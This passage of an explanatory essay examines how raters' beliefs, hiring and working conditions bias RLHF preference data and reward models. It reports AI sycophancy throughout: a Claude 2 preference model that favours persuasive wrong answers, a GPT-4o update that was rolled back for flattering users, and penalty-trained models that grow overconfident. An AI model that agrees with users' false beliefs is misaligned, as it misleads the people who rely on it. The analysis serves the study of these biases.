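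AI raters can introduce a tilt that people don't have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with criteria that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions.

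### Authors and strangers as raters

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or save the user from embarrassment, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and reward their own opinion, which is the belief-driven explanation at issue here. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse under author-coupled labelling, because authors nearly always share the beliefs in their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture but don't test it.

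The comparison of the three preference data sets comes closest to a test. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people normally judge answers to their own messages, and both data sets show a clear preference for agreement. Community Alignment shows almost none, but it also has different raters, prompts and instructions, and it offers four answers at a time instead of two. Any of these could explain the difference.

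Studies with strangers as raters give the conjecture mixed support. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues hadn't written the prompts and, as the conjecture predicts, showed no overall preference for sycophancy. However, the sycophantic answers included gushing praise for the question, which may annoy a stranger more than agreement without praise would.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers, who had no internet access, to choose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for the error. A preference model picked the persuasive answers as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Having someone other than the user rate the answers doesn't help when that person can't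 spot the error either.

The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had the same weakness. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive wrong answer to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the hardest misconceptions. With a perfect judge, about 25% would have. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2 but not others, and the model was already sycophantic before that training began.

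A direct test of the conjecture would give the same pair of answers to the author of the prompt, a stranger who shares the author's belief and a stranger who doesn't. One answer would agree with the author and the other would disagree, with equally good arguments. If the author and the like-minded stranger favoured agreement equally and the other stranger didn't, shared belief would be the likely cause. If the author favoured it more than the like-minded stranger, the difference would come from having one's own opinion under discussion. If all three favoured it equally, raters would be rewarding kindness towards the user. If one kind of rater chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and another 50%, detecting the difference would take about 390 judgments from each.

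### What users reward when they rate their own conversations

Users who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions are also author-coupled raters, and they have no guidelines to follow. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues cite this account as an example of a developer giving too much weight to short-term preferences. The case fits the conjecture, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed other things in the same update.

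Experiments on whether users like sycophancy seem to conflict. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophancy made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. In one experiment in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic answers rated their quality 0.38 points higher, trusted the AI more, were more likely to say they would use it again (by 0.51 points), and were more convinced that they had been in the right (by 1.08 points). According to a summary of earlier experiments in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants even rated sycophantic models as less biased. Similarly, in PARETO, people rated one-sided answers that favoured their own side about as fair as balanced ones.

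In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for extra sycophancy. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, they discussed their initial leaning with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident about it. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the other chatbot.

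Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence (p < 0.10) that they were less willing to use it again when their choice could affect which chatbot they got. They made more moderate decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot than after no conversation, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further towards their initial leaning.

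Both results can be true. The experiment on personal conflicts compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to resist sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like some validation and dislike too much, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out that existing chatbots may already be close to the level users prefer. The tasks also differed, and someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want support more than someone choosing an investment.

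A reward model could favor more agreement than users like. If most of its training pairs compare a mildly agreeable answer with a blunt one, raters will usually prefer the more agreeable answer. A model that has learned to give agreement a fixed positive weight will then keep giving higher scores to more agreeable answers, even when they are too agreeable for users, and training will push the assistant toward such answers.

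### Penalising agreement

Developers can try to correct the reward without collecting new labels. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The answers that the Claude 2 preference model scored highest were less sycophantic with this exchange than without it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

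corrected reward = reward − λ × A,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. They set λ just high enough that training doesn't make agreement more common than it was at the start. In the 60:40 example λ is 0.405, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the model agreeing with the error 30% of the time instead of 76%. If training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero. They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

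The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't remove the 30% that was there before. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be hard to tell from neutrality when an answer merely leaves out the awkward facts. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested their own minimal version in training.

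Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on long answers. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), but the model became more confident and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

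A penalty on agreement could have side effects of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues looked at answers to people who had described their own bad behaviour online, and found that answers siding with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalising agreement might therefore make answers longer, or it might teach a model to find fault with users. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough evidence to rule out such side effects. The researchers recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers a model gives after training, because tests on a fixed set of answers can't show what the model will do in place of the penalised behaviour.

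The penalty also requires someone to decide which users are wrong. That is feasible for the claim that muscle turns into fat, but not for Ruth's and Daniel's questions about wages, where informed people disagree. If the developer penalised agreement with Ruth alone, it would be taking Daniel's side. If it penalised agreement with both, the assistant would learn to contradict whoever asked.

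## From one biased rater to a pool of raters

Most of the evidence that people's beliefs affect how they read is about individuals, but a reward model learns from a pool of raters. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, every rater in a company's pool chooses the one they agree with 64% of the time, which matches the average political bias in the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined. The pool as a whole could be just as biased, much less biased or not biased at all, depending on what the raters believe, what they are judging and how the company hired and trained them.

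### No single bias score

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that people who show a lot of myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for opinions one cares about, on one topic tend not to show a lot on another. If a company tested Ruth once and found her prone to confirmation bias, that result would probably not justify giving all her labels less weight. Bias varies more reliably between beliefs than between people, because some beliefs regularly produce more of it than others. Edwards and Smith's experiment fits this, since the bias they found on five issues almost disappeared on the other two. A company may therefore learn more from looking for prompts that produce bias than from looking for biased raters.

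A newer study, *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026), found a little more consistency. It asked 1,359 Germans to judge 20 factual claims as true or false, about either climate and energy or migration and security. The correct answer sometimes suited the left (Arctic summer ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today) and sometimes the right (an electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol one). A person's bias score was the difference between their accuracy on claims where the correct answer suited the left and on claims where it suited the right. The direction of people's bias on one topic correlated moderately with its direction on the other (0.35), but the strength of their bias hardly did (0.10). The strength of people's bias about climate explained only about 1% of the differences in the strength of their bias about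 migration.

Each topic had so few claims that the scores are imprecise, so the true correlations are probably higher. The participants also judged bare claims partly from memory, and some may have heard more of the facts that suit their side. Still, the difference between the direction and strength of bias matters for a pool, because raters from the same political camp can push labels the same way on several topics even if none of them is especially biased in general.

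Hiring more educated or thoughtful raters probably wouldn't help much. In the German study, education was unrelated to the strength of bias (0.01), and people who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (0.15). In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, myside bias explained a considerable part of the variation in who believed false claims, but it was not reliably related to any of 15 personal traits, including reflectiveness and open-mindedness.

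Ability does help with a related mistake, which Stanovich and Toplak call belief bias. Many people accept the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. They write that education reduces belief bias more easily than myside bias, which involves convictions. A well-educated rater may therefore be better at noticing a faulty argument for a true conclusion, but no fairer to an unwelcome answer about immigration.

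### Group averages and individual raters

Companies rarely know what their raters believe, but they often know their age, gender and education. Using such traits to predict a person's labels risks the ecological fallacy, the assumption that the members of a group resemble its average. Suppose 60% of older raters and 50% of younger ones prefer the more formal of two answers, and the pool has equal numbers of each. With thousands of raters, this difference would be beyond doubt. But a researcher who knows each rater's age will predict their choices correctly 55% of the time (60% for older raters and 50% for younger ones), the same as one who guesses "formal" for everybody.

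Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much such traits help predict a person's judgments. They took 111,780 judgments that 5,002 Americans had made about whether online comments were toxic, and trained a model to predict each person's judgments separately, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added a layer for each group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

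The real groups made no significant difference. For men, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy without any groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. Random groups scored highest for most categories of people, though never by a significant margin. The model had already learned from about 22 judgments per person, so this result shows that traits add little once a person's habits are known. Traits might still help predict what a new rater will do.

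Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested predictions for raters who weren't in the training data. They trained a small Llama 3 model, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, on 2,614 people's judgments of how intimate, offensive, polite, positive or safe various texts were. For people in the training data, giving the model each rater's ID number improved its predictions far more than giving it their age, gender, race and education, and adding those traits to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new people, the traits were almost useless. In the training data, they had helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique, because the model could use the combination as an ID number.

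Some earlier studies found clear differences between groups of raters, and part of the reason may be statistical. In the POPQUORN data set, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 items. If one 60-year-old is strict, an analysis that treats all ratings as independent counts that person as about 50 pieces of evidence that 60-year-olds are strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this by giving each person their own baseline. They found no clear overall effect of any personal characteristic in POPQUORN or in a second data set of hate speech ratings.

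Raters' characteristics still mattered for particular texts. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Beliefs can work the same way. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs were more lenient than other raters about some posts and slightly stricter about others, so their average rating across a mix of posts could look ordinary. A researcher looking for belief-driven reading should therefore examine how particular people judge particular texts, not how strict they are overall.

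*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of information for predicting a person's ratings: their traits, a sample of their past ratings, and a "value profile", which is a description of their values that a language model writes from such a sample. Across four large data sets, past ratings improved predictions the most, and the best profiles kept more than 70% of that improvement. Traits added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. The study also included AI preference labels from PRISM, but there were only 8,000, so those results were noisy.

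In a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, sorting raters into two groups by value profile preserved 60% of the useful information about them. Raters can evidently form blocs that don't follow age or gender, as they did in PARETO, so a company that balances its pool by age and gender can't assume that it has balanced the raters' beliefs. But value profiles don't separate values from bias, because the language model that writes them puts down whatever fits the ratings. If Ruth overlooks weak evidence for conclusions she likes, the model might write that she values concrete examples.

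### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging over more raters removes biases only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a rater's bias varies from question to question, sometimes favouring one answer and sometimes the other, with an average of zero and a variance of s². Let r be the correlation between two raters' biases across questions. The average bias of n raters then has a variance of

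s² × ( r + (1 − r) / n ).

The formula comes from adding the n raters' variances, s² each, and the n(n − 1) covariances between them, r × s² each, then dividing by n² because the average divides the sum by n. The formula's second term shrinks as the pool grows, but the first doesn't. The table gives the share of one rater's variance that remains after averaging.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
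|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

If raters' biases have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging a hundred raters leaves about 11% of the variance of one rater's bias, compared with 1% if the biases were uncorrelated. The typical size of the bias is the square root of the variance, so it falls to about a third of one rater's bias rather than a tenth, and adding another 900 raters barely reduces it further.

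Raters can also have a low average correlation when they form two opposed blocs. If Ruth's group and Daniel's group have exactly opposite biases, a pool of 50 from each has no average bias, which is better than 100 independent raters would do. With 60 from one group and 40 from the other, the average correlation between raters is only 0.03, but 4% of the variance remains, four times as much as with independent raters. A company that knows its raters' beliefs can therefore reduce bias on a question by balancing the pool, even if every rater is biased.

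Hiring through several vendors could help in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use an equivalent formula from survey research to calculate how many independent raters a pool is worth. If 1,000 raters work in five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster and none between clusters, they are worth about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, 1,000 raters in a single cluster would be worth about 10, and 50 clusters of 20 would be worth about 345. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

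Measuring r is hard because researchers can't tell from ordinary labels whether raters agree because they share a bias or because they all recognise the better answer. To separate the two, they would need pairs of known or matched quality, as in the experiment with reversed conclusions. The formula also leaves out any shared bias that is the same on every question, such as a general preference for long answers, which averaging doesn't reduce.

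### How hiring and training align raters

The way companies choose raters affects how correlated the raters' judgments are. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly by how often their rankings matched those of its researchers. A test like this screens out careless applicants, but it can also favour applicants who share the researchers' opinions.

Suppose half the applicants think like Ruth and half like Daniel, and the researchers agree with Daniel. The test has 20 pairs of answers, five of them about immigration and wages, and applicants pass if they match the researchers on at least 15. Daniel's group matches the researchers 80% of the time on all pairs. Ruth's group does too, except on the five pairs about wages, where it matches them 20% of the time. About 80% of Daniel's group will pass but only 20% of Ruth's, so the company will hire four people like Daniel for every one like Ruth.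 Answer A, which says that immigration lowers wages, will win 32% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the reward gap will move from zero to −0.75. Raters will also agree with each other on such pairs 56% of the time, up from 50%, so the new pool will look more reliable. Removing raters who often disagree with their colleagues, as the HelpSteer2 project did, could have a similar effect after hiring.

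A guideline can make each rater less biased while making the pool as a whole more biased. For example, one rater's bias might have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is shared with the other raters and 0.9 is individual. A detailed but slightly slanted guideline might cut the individual part to 0.3 and raise the shared part to 0.2. The variance of a single rater's bias would then fall from 1 to 0.5, but the variance of the average bias of 100 raters would rise from 0.109 to 0.203. A reward model learns from the whole pool, so it could end up more biased even though every rater has improved. If the guideline were accurate, as a rule to reject false premises usually is, the shared part could fall too.

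No guideline settles every case, so raters have some latitude. Buyl and colleagues studied two data sets with safety labels, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and concluded that raters often used this latitude arbitrarily, sometimes choosing against the principles the researchers used to assess their choices. But the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had largely decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, so some may have been applying other sensible standards. Buyl and colleagues contrast raters with judges, whose precedents build up slowly enough for others to review and correct them. A company could imitate precedent by giving raters worked examples of difficult comparisons. These would make raters more consistent but would also spread any bias of the people who wrote them.

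### Shared working conditions

Raters can also share a bias because they do the same stressful work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged strain may change which answers raters prefer. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from other work for the same vendor, such as content moderation.

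The paper has no data to test this hypothesis. Its calculations show only that a modest effect could reach the reward model. Suppose raters produce 20% of the labels while under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the comforting answer would otherwise win half the time, it now wins 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Under the assumptions of the earlier sycophancy example, with β at 5, training would then raise the share of comforting answers from 30% to 44%.

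The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank AI answers, and none that strain from moderation work has affected preference labels. A warm, validating assistant is also weak evidence of such an effect, because its developer may have wanted it to be warm.

A company with timestamps and rater IDs could test this hypothesis. The preference for comforting answers should grow as a rater spends more time on distressing material, and it should be strongest on prompts about distress and weak on neutral ones. If labels stay stable after the company accounts for changes in topics, guidelines and AI models, the hypothesis loses support. Checking how often raters agree wouldn't be enough, since raters under the same strain might agree more. The effect would come from a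 rater's condition rather than a belief, so it wouldn't be confirmation bias, but it could be just as hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality in the labels.

### Splitting ratings into their parts

A researcher can measure several kinds of variation at once by having every rater judge every item, and some items twice. Statisticians then divide each rating into

rating = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + residual.

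Nvidia's scale scores pairs of answers from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring the second answer. The item part is how far raters on average favour the second answer in a particular pair. The rater part is one person's tendency to favour second answers, whatever they contain. The rater-by-item part is a person's lasting difference from the other raters on a particular pair, such as Ruth's preference for answer A. The residual is what changes when the same person judges the same pair again.

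Opposed beliefs therefore add to the rater-by-item part. A belief that nearly all raters share adds to the item part, which also includes real differences in quality.

Unless each rater rates some items more than once, we can't separate the rater-by-item part from the residual. If Ruth rates a pair −2 and Daniel rates it +2, we can't tell from one rating each whether they firmly disagree or are both guessing.

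Half the average squared difference between a person's first and second ratings of the same pair estimates the residual variance. Subtracting this from the combined variance of the two parts leaves the rater-by-item variance. For example, if the combined variance is 1.5 and the average squared difference is 1.0, the residual variance is 0.5 and the rater-by-item variance is 1.0. If the average squared difference is 2.8 instead, the residual variance is 1.4, which leaves only 0.1 for stable differences between raters.

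Many published analyses do not separate raters' systematic reactions to particular items from random noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven AI models score the same texts, explains that its residual combines "idiosyncratic noise" with systematic differences in how particular models interpret particular texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses people's labels for tweets and estimates a variance of 33.72 for the tweet, 5.54 for the rater and 0.30 for the language. Most of the variation came from the tweets, and raters' gender had no significant effect. Because the analysis has no rater-by-item term, it can show that some raters apply a label more readily than others, but not that two raters disagree about which tweets deserve it.

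Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, give a fuller breakdown for a task some way from ordinary preference labelling. Eight AI models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three people rated every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the emotion. The variance divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% |
| Rater-by-sentence | 22.9% |
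| Sentence | 7.3% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

Smaller components make up the rest, and the breakdown leaves out average differences between the AI models. The three raters gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, which explains the large rater share. With only three raters, a generous one can change that share a great deal.

These percentages wouldn't apply to a choice between two answers. A strict rater marks both answers down, so the strictness cancels out. A rater's tendency to give high scores to all the summaries of a particular sentence, which the 22.9% measures, cancels out too. A rater's lasting preference for one summary of a sentence over another is mostly in the residual, mixed with random error, because nobody rated the same summary twice. The study therefore can't show how much of the raters' disagreement over the better summary would persist if they rated the same summaries again.

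Sadab and Sakhawat's results show how much a ranking can depend on a small panel. Removing one rater changed which AI model ranked first in two of three cases. A conventional test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population found none. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and that three raters couldn't reach it however many sentences they rated. As with the pool formula, collecting more labels from the same few people doesn't remove the effect of their individual tendencies.

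### A design for preference labels

It isn't practical for every rater in a large project to judge every item, but raters can share a smaller set. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 11,143 raters and 50,070 comments, including 70 reference comments with more than 200 raters each. These shared comments make it easier to compare raters who otherwise saw different material. The project's statistical model gives each comment a score for hatefulness and each rater a single score for severity. In a choice between two answers, a rater's severity would apply equally to both and cancel out, so a version for preference labels would need to estimate how each rater's choices depend on the topic and on what the answers conclude.

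A first study could have 40 raters judge the same 150 pairs, half on contested topics and half on everyday requests such as shortening an email. The researchers would record the raters' beliefs well before the first session. Several weeks after it, the raters would judge 50 of the pairs again, with the answers in the opposite order so that they couldn't simply repeat a remembered "left" or "right". The 8,000 judgments would take about 400 hours at three minutes each. If differences between raters that persisted across both sessions were much larger on the contested topics, and the raters' beliefs predicted them, belief would be a likely source. If these differences were equally large on everyday requests, that would suggest that much of the stable disagreement comes from taste. If raters often reversed their own choices on both kinds of pair, like the inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms,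 that would suggest error or unsettled opinion.

An important bias could account for only a small share of the variance. Suppose two equally large groups with opposite beliefs judge equally good answers, and 64% of each group's choices favour the answer it agrees with. If a choice counts as −1 or +1, each group's average is 0.28 away from zero, so stable disagreement accounts for 0.28², or about 8%, of the variance, and the residual for the other 92%. But if a company hired only one of the groups, its reward model would learn a reward gap of almost 0.6 in favour of that group's opinion.
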